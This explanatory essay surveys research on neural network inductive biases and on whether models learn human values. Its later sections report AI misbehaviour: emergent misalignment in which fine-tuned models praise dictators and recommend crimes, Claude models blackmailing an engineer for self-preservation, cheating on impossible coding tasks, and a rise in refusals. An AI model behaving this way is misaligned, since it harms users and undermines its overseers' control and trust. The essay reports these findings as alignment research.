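One method, which involves no training, is to give a network random weights, record which function it computes, and repeat this many times. A function that turns up often takes up a large share of the possible weight settings, so a training method with no bias of its own would probably find it. This is practical only for small networks and common functions. Researchers would almost certainly never see a function that appears once in a trillion samples.

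Researchers can also train many networks, from different starting weights, on data that several rules fit, then test them on cases where the rules disagree. If 900 of 1,000 apprentices trained on the judge's published cases forbid the boxing match, training favors the harm rule for that architecture and those cases. The result reflects the combined effects of the architecture and gradient descent.

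When two rules cannot fit the same data, researchers can compare how quickly networks learn each one. The two tasks have to be closely matched. If one contains more randomness, any learner would do worse on it, so slower learning on that task would not show that training prefers the other rule.

### Two features and one unit

A small example shows how random weights can favor some rules. Suppose a single unit sees whether an act harms someone and whether that person withheld consent. Each input is 1 for yes and −1 for no, and the unit forbids the act if

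w₁ × harm + w₂ × no consent + b > 0

The weights w₁ and w₂ and the offset b are independent draws from the same bell curve. There are four kinds of act and therefore 16 possible rules. If b is larger in size than the two weights combined, the verdict is always the same. If one weight is larger in size than the other weight and b combined, only that weight's feature matters. Otherwise the unit combines the two features. The probabilities follow from the geometry of the bell curve:

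| Kind of rule | Number of rules | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| Always forbid, or always permit | 2 | 10.8% |
| Depends on one feature | 4 | 10.8% |
| Joins both features with "and" or "or" | 8 | 4.4% |
| Forbids when exactly one feature is present, or the reverse | 2 | 0% |

A rule picked evenly from all 16 would have a probability of 6.25 percent.

Now suppose the judge's cases include only acts with both features, which the judge forbids, and acts with neither, which the judge permits. Four rules fit: forbid harm, forbid lack of consent, forbid either, or forbid only the two together. Among random units that fit, 36 percent follow the harm rule, 36 percent the consent rule, and 14 percent each of the others. The chance that such a unit forbids the boxing match is exactly 50 percent. A preference for simple rules does not help here, because the harm rule and the consent rule are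 equally simple.

If the judge then forbids the boxing match, only "forbid harm" and "forbid either" remain. These rules differ on harmless acts done without consent, which 71 percent of the remaining units permit. The preference for single-feature rules now leads to a definite prediction about a case the data leave open.

### A built-in preference for simple functions

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied rules that give a yes-or-no answer for each combination of seven yes/no features. There are 128 combinations, so there are 2^128 possible rules, or about 3 × 10^38. They drew 100 million random weight settings for a network with ten layers of 40 units, which can represent all of these rules. To measure a rule's complexity, K, they wrote its 128 answers as a string of zeros and ones and checked how well the string compressed.

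The probability of a rule with complexity K was roughly proportional to 2^(−K). The number of such rules grows roughly as 2^K, which cancels the fall in probability, so a random network is about equally likely to compute a rule of any given complexity. If the probability fell slightly more slowly, as 2^(−0.9K), rules with a complexity of 100 bits would together be about 1,000 times as likely as the simplest ones.

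Mingard and colleagues weakened the preference for simple rules by drawing the weights from a wider bell curve, which works for units that use the S-shaped function tanh. With a standard deviation of 8 instead of 1, the simplest rules still had about 10^25 times the average probability, but there were so many complex rules that together they had most of the probability.

The researchers then trained both versions of the network on 64 of the 128 cases until they made no mistakes, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 rules fit the training cases. When the target was simple, the network with the stronger preference generalized much better than the other. When the target was very complex, both did badly. The first network typically learned a rule simpler than the target, and the second a rule more complex.

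A short formula predicted these results quite well:

share of trained networks with complexity K ∝ P(K) × (1 − ε)^m

Here P(K) is the probability that random weights give a rule of complexity K, ε is the error of the most accurate rules of that complexity, and m is the number of training cases. The last factor is the chance that a rule with error ε fits all m cases. For a rule that is wrong 10 percent of the time, the chance of fitting 64 cases is about 0.1 percent. Training would therefore favor this rule over the true one only if random weights produced it more than 800 times as often.

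The formula does not include gradient descent, which suggests that most of the preference was there before training. The experiment does not fully separate this earlier preference from the effect of gradient descent, because widening the bell curve also changes where gradient descent starts. Networks trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits and on 5,000 small photographs showed the same general pattern, making more errors when their starting weights were drawn from a wider bell curve.

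### How the preference depends on the architecture

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Neural Redshift* that some architectures do not favor simple functions. They assigned random weights to networks with two inputs and plotted each network's output as a grayscale image. A simple function gives a smooth image, and a complex one looks like noise. With the common ReLU unit, which turns negative numbers into zero, nearly every network gave a smooth image, whatever its depth or the size of its weights. With tanh or sine units, the images became much more complex as depth or weight size increased.

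Layer normalization, which rescales the numbers inside a layer to a standard spread, removed the effect of weight size. Residual connections, which let signals bypass a layer, pushed networks toward simple functions, while multiplying internal signals together, as attention does, pushed networks toward complex ones. Making networks wider had no effect. A transformer contains parts that push in both directions, and on balance an untrained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, produced fairly repetitive text. How repetitive the text was depended on the activation function, the fixed nonlinear function in each unit.

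These differences carried over to trained networks. In one task, a network received a list of whole numbers and had to decide whether their sum left a remainder of at most M/2 when divided by M. For smaller M, the correct answer changes more often as the sum grows. Networks with the common unit solved the version with M = 10. With M = 7 and M = 4, they could learn the training examples perfectly but failed on new ones. Some networks with other activation functions learned all three versions after the researchers adjusted the scale of the networks' internal signals.

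A preference for simplicity can also lead to the wrong rule. Teney and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits next to a colored band, with labels that matched both the digit and the color. Networks with a strong preference for simple functions relied on the color. Networks with a moderate preference were best at recognizing the digit, and those that preferred more complex functions did worse.

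### Why transformers avoid sensitive functions

Average sensitivity, described earlier as a way to compare moral judgment with parity, is another measure of complexity. For n inputs, it is n for parity but only proportional to √n for a majority vote. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) explains why transformers tend to learn functions with low average sensitivity.

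Because attention averages over the input positions, flipping one of n inputs usually changes the result only slightly, by an amount on the order of 1/n. To compute parity, a transformer has to magnify that tiny change into a different verdict. Layer normalization can do this, because it divides by the spread of the numbers in a layer, and dividing by a very small spread gives a large result. But small changes to the weights disturb this magnification. Hahn and Rofin prove that, for a wide enough transformer whose verdicts are 1 and −1, long inputs give

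average squared change in output ≥ about (average sensitivity) / n

even when the change to the weights is as small as we like. For parity the right side is 1, which is the error of a network that always outputs 0, halfway between the two verdicts. For a majority vote, or a rule that reads only the first input, it shrinks toward zero as inputs get longer. Transformers that compute parity on long inputs are therefore isolated points among the possible weight settings. Random weights almost never land on them, and gradient descent has difficulty finding them.

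Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits. As the inputs got longer, solutions for parity became steadily more fragile, while solutions for the other functions hardly changed. In another experiment, they made up random rules on 10 bits and trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs. A random rule has an average sensitivity of about 5. The transformers learned rules that were less sensitive than the true ones, especially when they were trained on few inputs.

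Writing out intermediate steps makes parity easier to learn and also makes the solutions much less fragile. The theorem applies only to very long inputs and to transformers that give a single output after reading the whole input in both directions, whereas most chatbots read from left to right. It describes where solutions lie but not the path that training takes. Whether low sensitivity helps a network generalize depends on whether the real target also has low sensitivity.

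### Architecture or gradient descent?

If most of the bias comes from the architecture, researchers can study it without training anything. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), an earlier paper by Mingard and three co-authors, supported the idea that it does. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains a network using a small random batch of examples at each step. The paper found that, to a first approximation, SGD reaches each function as often as one would by picking at random from the weight settings that fit the data.

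In 2022 Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues tested the idea with a procedure called Guess and Check, which draws random weights until a network fits every training example. They reported that these networks generalized about as well as trained ones. They proposed the volume hypothesis, that good solutions take up much more of the weight space than bad ones.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a flaw in the comparison. Chiang and colleagues had used starting weights so large that SGD almost stopped learning once it had fitted the examples. Peleg and Hein collected 2,000 networks per method that could tell handwritten 0s from 7s on 16 training images. On new images, Guess and Check networks were right 82.8 percent of the time, SGD networks with the large starting weights 83.6 percent, and SGD networks with standard starting weights 96.3 percent.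 Making the networks wider helped SGD but not Guess and Check. Making them deeper hurt both, so the effect of depth seemed to come from the architecture.

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that both sides can be right in a simplified problem, where a network has to reconstruct a table of numbers with a simple structure from a few measurements. Guess and Check becomes no better than drawing weights once and ignoring the data as the network gets wider, but it becomes perfect as a suitably normalized network without nonlinear units gets deeper. Gradient descent did well throughout the paper's experiments.

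The number of examples matters as well. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, compared the two methods on up to 600 images, far more than Guess and Check can handle. They used a random walk through the weight settings that becomes less likely to enter regions it has already visited often. The strength of the discouragement each region needs gives an estimate of its size. The largest of these calculations took nearly four weeks. For one network on handwritten digits, the results were:

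| Training images | Typical random network that fits | Gradient descent | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

The difference shrank in most of the other comparisons too, though not at every step. The networks were small and each weight could only be 1 or −1, so we can't assume the trend holds for language models. Still, the trend explains much of the disagreement, because Peleg and Hein used at most 32 examples and a study that favored the volume hypothesis used many more. The architecture alone can make a network generalize far better than chance, and gradient descent often improves on that substantially, especially when examples are scarce.

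Pakman and colleagues also relate the probability that random weights produce a function to the number of examples needed to learn it. If that probability is p for the target function, Guess and Check tries about 1/p functions before it succeeds, so it behaves roughly like a learner with 1/p candidate rules. If the judge's rule has a probability of 2^(−30), the finite-class formula gives about 480 rulings for 95 percent accuracy with 95 percent confidence, compared with 14.5 million for a learner with no preferences.

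### How people and networks draw inferences

A network could favor simple functions and still generalize quite differently from people. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) directly compared networks and people in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, using inferences such as "Ann is taller than Bo and Bo is taller than Cy, so Ann is taller than Cy."

The study distinguishes two strategies. In geometric inference, a learner has already placed the items along an internal scale and compares their positions, so items far apart are easier to compare. In algebraic inference, a learner works through the stated relations one at a time, so comparing items far apart takes more steps, which leaves more room for error.

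Forty people learned the order of seven items. When tested on those items without useful reminders, they were more accurate on pairs that were far apart in the order. When they saw new items with the relations written out, they were slower and less accurate on such pairs. Small transformers showed the same reversal in accuracy. So did 15 of 18 large language models when tested on facts they had to recall, such as countries' populations, and on the heights of invented people given in the prompt.

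When the small transformers read relations that contradicted the order they had learned, their immediate answers still followed that order. If they could write out enough steps, they came to follow the new relations. People's beliefs interfere with their reasoning in a similar way.

The matching errors are good evidence that people and transformers use similar strategies on this task. But the researchers first trained the small transformers to reason step by step, and the large models learned from human writing, so the similarity may come largely from the training data. The study also leaves open whether people and networks would choose the same rule when several fit.

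Simplicity doesn't fully explain why networks use geometric representations. In the memorized-graph experiments described earlier, Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that models formed a map of the whole graph even when a lookup table of its links would have been just as short. They traced the effect in a two-layer model to ordinary training on prediction, but the cause in transformers is still unknown.

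### Impossible languages

Linguists have proposed that some rules could not occur in any human language, such as a rule that marks a verb by counting four words ahead. Noam Chomsky and two co-authors wrote in 2023 that language models "are incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible." If they are right, models lack the bias that shapes human languages.

In *Mission*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested this by training small GPT-2 models on English and on altered versions of it. Some versions shuffled the words of each sentence, others reversed part or all of it, and others moved a verb's marker four words or tokens to the right. The researchers trained five models on each version and measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing among at each token, so lower is better. The models learned English most efficiently and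 had the highest perplexity on randomly shuffled sentences.

Random shuffling is a weak test of human-like bias, because it destroys information and makes the next word harder for any learner to predict. Reversing a text is a better test because it preserves the information. An ideal predictor would do equally well on the original and the reversed text, so a difference in performance would be due to the learner.

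Tests on more languages gave mixed results. *Anything Goes?* (2025) found that GPT-2 tended to learn real languages better than impossible ones, but Russian, Turkish and Arabic, for example, had higher perplexity than English with its words shuffled in groups of three. Comparisons between languages are hard to interpret, since Russian may be less predictable per token than English. Comparing each language with an altered version of itself avoids this problem. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv, Lan and Chemla, 2025) did this for nine languages and found that in most cases GPT-2 learned both versions equally easily, and sometimes it learned the impossible version better.

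The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) argues that a model of human learning should fail on every impossible language, so a language model that easily learns even a few of them is not a model of human learning. On this view, the impossible languages that are harder for models to learn are just more complex or more random. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) objects that Kallini and colleagues had no principled way to rank some languages as more impossible than others.

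*Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025) defends the approach, partly because the human side of the comparison is hard to study, since nobody could ethically raise children on an impossible language. A later study, *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), again found an advantage for natural language, with a final loss of 0.83 compared with 1.81 for reversed text. The study trained only one model per condition, so it is weak evidence against the results from nine languages. GPT-2 has some biases that favor natural language, but they do not reliably match the limits that linguists attribute to people.

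### Giving a network a different bias

Researchers can also change a network's bias on purpose. R. Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths (2025), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, started from a Bayesian learner. Such a learner assigns each possible language a prior probability before it sees any data, then updates these probabilities as examples arrive. It can learn from very few examples but is too slow for large amounts of real text.

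To transfer the prior, McCoy and Griffiths sampled many artificial languages from it. For each language, they trained a copy of the network on a few example strings and tested it on new strings from the same language. They adjusted the network's starting weights so that copies would do better after this brief training. After many languages, the network could learn a new artificial language from a few examples, much as the Bayesian learner does. It could also learn parts of English grammar from ordinary sentences, as other neural networks can.

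A network's architecture therefore does not fix its preferences, since different starting weights can change them. Giving a network human-like moral preferences in the same way would require a formal prior over human values to sample from. McCoy and Griffiths had such a prior for languages, but nobody has one for values. Ordinary pretraining on human writing may have a similar effect without a specified prior, but then researchers have to find out which preferences it has produced.

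### From small networks to large models

These studies support fairly definite predictions about small networks trained from random weights. When several rules fit the data, a network with standard components will usually learn one that compresses well. If the network is a transformer, the rule will usually also have low average sensitivity. With seven features, researchers can estimate how often training will find rules of each level of complexity.

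Predictions about a large language model are much less certain. It is infeasible to draw random weights until such a model fits its training data, and by the time people fine-tune it, its weights are far from random. Mingard and colleagues think that much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that training adds to the original bias toward simplicity.

Pretraining also changes what counts as simple. The rule "forbid what harms" is enormously complex as a function of the letters on a page, but it may be one of the simplest rules available to a model that already represents harm internally. "Forbid what the writer seems to disapprove of" may be just as simple for that model, and researchers cannot tell which rule it would learn by compressing a list of verdicts. They can find out by fine-tuning many copies of the model on verdicts that fit both rules, randomly shuffling the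 examples for each copy, then testing the copies on harmful acts that the writer praises.

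## Checking whether those preferences lead to human values

Children face much the same problem as the fine-tuned copies in that test, because the verdicts they hear fit many different rules. Most children still learn roughly the rules of the people around them, and researchers disagree about which prior assumptions make this possible.

### What children start with

When parents scold a child for hitting, they don't say whether standing by while someone else hits is just as bad. Most people come to think it isn't. They also treat intended harm differently from harm that was only foreseen, although few parents explain either distinction. Nativists such as John Mikhail and Susan Dwyer argue that children's moral rules go beyond the evidence children are given, so part of morality must be innate. This is the "poverty of the stimulus" argument, which Noam Chomsky made famous in the study of language.

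In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), the philosopher Shaun Nichols, with Kumar and other colleagues, replies that children have enough evidence. The paper relies on the size principle: if several nested hypotheses all fit the evidence, the smallest is the most probable. May's *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (2023) illustrates the principle with a friend who picks a die at random, rolls it 12 times and never gets more than 5. A ten-sided die would do this about once in 4,096 attempts and a six-sided die about once in nine, so the six-sided die is about 460 times as probable.

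Rules work the same way. If a rule has N possible violations, and examples are random picks from them, then

Pr(n particular examples) = (1/N)^n

Suppose N is twice as large for a rule against causing or allowing a harm as for a rule against only causing it. Five examples that all involve causing harm then favor the narrower rule by 2^5, or 32 to 1. May reports that in a collection of recorded conversations, adults mostly talk to children about what the children themselves should or shouldn't do.

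*Learning social rules* (2016) describes some of the experiments. Participants saw examples of rule violations in which someone's action caused an outcome. They extended the rule to other acts with other outcomes, but not to cases where someone failed to prevent an outcome. Ayars and Nichols (2017) note in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* that a single example was enough. By the calculation above, one example favors the narrower rule by only 2 to 1, so the participants probably expected a rule about acts from the start.

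Nativists can explain this expectation as an innate bias. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people learn it as an overhypothesis, a generalization about what kinds of rules there are. Someone who has opened several bags of marbles and found only one color in each will guess the color of all the marbles in a new bag after seeing one. Similarly, most rules that people learn are about acts, so they expect the next one to be too. The single-example result fits both accounts, because anyone old enough to take part has already learned many rules.

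The two sides also disagree about acts that no rule mentions. In *Unspoken Rules*, Nichols and Gaus write that a learner can assume either that whatever nobody has forbidden is permitted, or that whatever nobody has permitted is forbidden. Mikhail treats the first assumption as part of an innate moral grammar. Nichols argues that children can infer it from how adults teach, since a teacher who lists only prohibitions implies that everything else is allowed. In a related study, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir found that statistical inference can explain, without appeal to an inborn tribal bias, why people learn rules that bind only their own group.

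Both sides assume a good deal of prior structure. Nativists hold that children start with specifically moral expectations. In Nichols's account, children learn the rules through general statistical reasoning, but they can only consider the candidate rules if they can already represent causing, allowing, intending and foreseeing. The size principle also requires the examples to be a fair sample of violations. If parents comment on whatever toddlers do, and toddlers rarely get the chance to prevent a theft, the lack of examples about allowing theft is weak evidence that the rule doesn't cover it. The experiments also cover fairly simple distinctions, so a nativist can still ask how children learn the rules about self-defense, negligence or the duty to rescue.

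May suggests that AI could help settle the dispute, because a system that failed to learn moral rules under the conditions in which children learn them would be evidence against Nichols's view. Current language models are an imperfect test because they are trained on vastly more language than any child hears.

### Borrowing a human sense of similarity

A learner can also have a human-like prior without any rules in mind, if it groups actions as people do. Suppose a household robot gets a penalty for stealing candy. Whether it then avoids stealing coins depends on how similar it judges the two acts to be. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) tested how much this matters in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*.

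The researchers wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as refusing to pay a taxi driver after a ride. Two hundred people rated how similar the actions were, covering all 1,225 pairs. Another 200 people each rated the actions from 0 to 100 on one of ten dimensions, with 20 people per dimension. The researchers also collected similarity ratings from 20 language models and measured how closely each model's ratings matched the human ones. The rank correlations ranged from 0.06 to 0.40, so even the best model's ratings matched the human ones only moderately.

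The learner itself was a simple statistical method that used one model's similarity ratings and could not change them. It faced a multi-armed bandit problem, which means choosing repeatedly among options with unknown rewards. At each of 1,000 steps it picked one of ten actions and received roughly the average human rating as its reward. It learned on 25 of the actions, and the researchers then tested it on the other 25 with learning switched off. The predicted scores for new actions were

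ŷ = K*ᵀ K⁻¹ y

where y holds the scores of the known actions, K the similarities among them, and K* their similarities to the new actions. Under simplifying assumptions, Wynn and colleagues proved that errors in K* do more damage than equal errors in K.

The table gives the correlation between how closely a model matches human similarity judgments and each of three results. An action counted as bad if people had rated it below 50.

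| Value | Average reward while learning | Bad actions while learning | Average reward on new actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| Loyalty | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Social status | 0.13 | −0.19 | 0.55 |
| Compassion | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| Popularity | 0.24 | −0.20 | 0.45 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | −0.12 | 0.41 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | −0.18 | 0.35 |
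| Enjoyability | 0.31 | −0.15 | 0.23 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

Human-like similarity helped most with generalization, improving results for every value except difficulty, which Wynn and colleagues suspect depends too much on the individual. The evidence on safety during learning is mixed. For four of the values, including morality, learners with more human-like similarities took more bad actions, but the researchers say that most of these were just below the cutoff and that severely bad actions became much rarer.

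Every run had 1,000 steps, so the human data do not show how quickly the learners converged. In simulations with invented scores, learners given similarities closer to the ideal tended to need fewer steps (correlations of −0.61 to −0.74 between closeness and number of steps). But the researchers had computed the ideal similarities from the scores themselves, so an accurate set already contained much of what the learners had to learn.

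The choice of similarity measure can greatly affect how many immoral actions a learner takes. In a control experiment, a learner tested on new actions took about 18 immoral ones per run when it used human similarity judgments, and about 438 when it used similarity based on the length of the descriptions. Wynn and colleagues also gave nine chatbots the task as text. Most averaged less than one immoral action per run, which left little variation for similarity to explain.

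The actions all came from one category of an existing ethics dataset, and the raters were English speakers in the United States. The formula for ŷ also poses a problem for optimists, because a human sense of similarity makes it exactly as easy for this learner to generalize the opposite of human values as human values themselves. If we measure scores from the middle of the scale and reverse the sign of every score, all the predictions reverse too.

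### Two values, one dataset

Training can produce an AI with the wrong goal, a problem researchers first studied in game-playing agents. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far end of the level, so getting the coin and running to the end earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still dodged the obstacles skillfully but often ignored the coin and ran to the end. This is called goal misgeneralization, in which an agent's abilities carry over to new situations but it pursues an unintended goal there. Putting the coin elsewhere in some training levels made the failure less common.

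Those agents started from random weights, but a language model's earlier training can determine which of the candidates it learns. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a small Llama model on the same conversations, in which an assistant expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Before that, they had trained one copy on documents that attributed these preferences to a love of affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a love of American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

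The documents had to give the value as the reason for the behavior, not just mention the two together, according to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*. So in this experiment, when the data did not specify a value, the model adopted whichever value it had already learned to associate with the behavior. Ordinary pretraining data also contains many explanations of human behavior, but nobody selects them so that they all point to one value.

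### When narrow training spreads

The earlier finding that training a model to write bad code can make it behave badly in general comes from Jan Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code in 2025. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) summarizes the results. After 6,000 examples, the model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned (harmful or hostile) answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 percent on 48 questions fixed in advance. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. The broad change, called emergent misalignment, therefore depended on what the code implied about its writer.

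A learner that followed the size principle would have drawn a narrower conclusion, since 6,000 examples about code would be an unlikely coincidence if the rule were "do harm everywhere". But that inference treats the choice of questions as evidence, and fine-tuning of this kind typically trains the model only to predict the answers. "Write insecure code" and "do harm everywhere" imply the same answers to coding questions, so which rule the model learns depends on its inductive bias, not on the data.

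How far the harm spreads varies greatly between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehavior, such as deception and discrimination, on questions outside the field of training. For each kind they calculated

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

which is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the model now always misbehaves. The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B and had no clear relationship to size. Models trained on the same questions with good answers barely changed. Ministral also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence. And the fine-tuning method left much of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture untouched, which could explain the tiny shift.

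Domingues and colleagues also found that the original eight questions can miss a lot. On average across the models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to those questions but shifted discrimination by 0.18. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues also reproduced emergent misalignment, but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. A little good data appeared to reverse it quickly, but this effect mostly vanished once they controlled for answer length.

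Researchers disagree about why the harm spreads. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* attributes it to a few directions in the model's internal activity that exist before fine-tuning and work like a character the model can adopt. Suppressing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero, and adding them to a model without that fine-tuning produced misalignment in up to 45.4 percent of answers.

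Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model switches to an evil character. Across 12 combinations of models and datasets, they found that answers were more harmful the closer the question was to the training data in the original model's representation, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. The effect fell by roughly half when they rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, and kept the content the same. Suppressing a direction taken from a model trained on insecure code made a model trained on bad medical advice behave worse, so not all misaligned models share one direction.

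The correlation probably overstates the relationship, because Li, Dai and colleagues averaged the answers in groups of up to 20 questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict its later answers, and explained between 22 and 52 percent of the variation. Even so, similarity clearly matters here, as it did for Wynn and colleagues' learners. The same mechanism that can extend a lesson about stealing candy to stealing coins can also lead a model trained on bad medical advice to give bad advice about money.

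### Keeping the change narrow

Zhang and colleagues tried different learning schedules, hoping that training would settle on a solution that did the narrow task without the broad harm. They found none that was clearly better, though they may not have reached a truly different solution. Li, Dai and colleagues cite another 2026 study, in which Soligo and colleagues argue that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task.

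Extra constraints during training help. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues compared four of them in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. Two penalized the model for drifting from a safe version, either in its outputs or in its internal features. A third added an "evil" direction during training, which reduced the pressure on the model to develop one itself. The fourth mixed in ordinary examples of helpful answers, and it worked best with examples whose predictability differed greatly between an aligned model and a misaligned one. In effect, such examples show how to behave in the situations that the narrow data don't cover. Domingues and colleagues note that existing remedies reduce the spread of misalignment without fully removing it, and that some leave a model that passes standard tests but misbehaves when a prompt resembles its harmful training.

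### Good behavior spreads too

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and other OpenAI researchers looked for the same effect in the other direction. They replaced 5 percent of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and caution. The resulting model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 evaluations, by 9.1 percentage points on average. In a stricter test, all of the special conversations were about health, and the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. For example, on impossible programming tasks, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

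Rewarding general helpfulness on the same conversations brought no significant improvement, so the original reward was responsible for the gains, not just the conversations. The specially trained model did become more cautious, refusing 23.9 percent of requests in the alignment evaluations, up from 13.2 percent. But it was still ahead on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers compared only cases in which neither model refused.

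In *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic researchers Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found that explaining good behavior can work better than only demonstrating it. In their tests, an AI agent can protect itself or its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer. Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations lowered its rate of misbehavior only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

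A much smaller dataset, in which users described their own ethical dilemmas and the model gave thoughtful advice, did at least as well. The model reached about 1 percent with 3 million tokens of this data, compared with 85 million tokens of examples modeled on the test. The advice dataset also led to better results on a broader assessment of misbehavior. This is good evidence of generalization, because giving advice in a chat is very different from deciding whether to blackmail someone.

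Li, Wichers and colleagues obtained similar results by having models read about principles before fine-tuning. On the same kind of test, misbehavior fell from 68 to 5 percent in one model and from 54 to 7 percent in another. Neither the reading nor the fine-tuning alone reduced it nearly as much. Explanations also made models less likely to misinterpret their rules to justify misbehavior. One model did so 20 percent of the time after learning rules alone, 12 percent after learning more detailed rules, and 2 percent after learning the reasons for them.

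### Easy to reach in both directions

These results support the optimists' view that pretraining makes human moral concepts easy to reach, since a few million tokens about users' dilemmas could hardly teach a model ethics from scratch. But a model that has learned to tell kindness from cruelty can imitate either, and pretraining probably also explains why 6,000 pieces of bad code were enough to make a model praise dictators.

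A model can also retain a good concept after bad training without acting on it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that a Llama model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7 percent after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. The researchers then strengthened a direction for honesty that they had found in the model before this fine-tuning, and the rate fell to between 21 and 24 percent, depending on the method. The model could still represent honesty, but the fine-tuning had changed how much that representation influenced its answers.

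It is harder to show that good and bad behavior spread equally easily. When Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on bad medical advice, its score on a set of alignment questions dropped by 0.46. Training in good behavior that covered only health had raised a different model's score on such questions by just 0.04, but that model started at 0.94, so it could have gained at most 0.06. The two kinds of training also differed in method and amount. A fair comparison would start from a pretrained model with no training in good behavior, fine-tune some copies on good answers and others on bad answers to the same questions, and measure how far each kind of behavior spreads.

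Even if the two are equally easy at first, earlier training may make one easier than the other. After Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded a model for good traits, the same bad medical advice lowered its score on those questions by only 0.07. They caution that their comparison model had no reinforcement learning, so any long period of such training might have the same effect.

### Values by default

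The claim that AI learns human values by default depends on what "default" includes. Kutasov and colleagues have evidence against the claim if "default" means pretraining alone. They investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail and concluded that the models had not learned how to behave in such situations, so they did what pretraining text suggests an AI would do. Much of that text is science fiction about dangerous machines. Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training another model on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about admirable AIs cut its blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

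The Claude 4 models also had the usual training of a chatbot, if "default" includes that. Nearly all of their training in good behavior consisted of chats, which had been enough for earlier models that people mainly talked to, but not once the models could use tools and act on their own. Adding tools to the training conversations helped somewhat, even when the tools were useless for the task.

In these studies, good behavior spread well beyond the training examples once developers chose data that pointed to it, so pessimists can't conclude that good values fail to generalize. The models did fail on unfamiliar tasks, but short additional training fixed those failures, which would have been unlikely if the models lacked human moral concepts. Still, optimists can't assume that whatever data follow pretraining will produce good values. Careless programmers ordinarily produce insecure code, and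 some models that learned to write it began giving harmful advice to people who had asked about something else.

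## Testing what a trained model has learned

Suppose two rules for judging acts agree on 98 percent of cases. A model that has learned the wrong rule will still score about 98 percent on a random test, and its errors may look like noise because people's own verdicts vary. Researchers have debated this problem in detail in the case of Centaur, a language model that predicts what people do in psychology experiments.

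### New people and new tasks

Binz, Akata and colleagues presented the language model Centaur in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Nature, 2025). To build it, they wrote out 160 experiments as text, including 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 participants, and called the collection Psych-101. In some experiments people chose between slot machines with unknown payoffs, and in others they picked gambles or remembered letters. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, on the transcripts. They left its original weights unchanged and trained extra ones, equal to 0.15 percent of the original number. Only people's choices counted toward the loss, so training rewarded the model for predicting what people did, including their mistakes.

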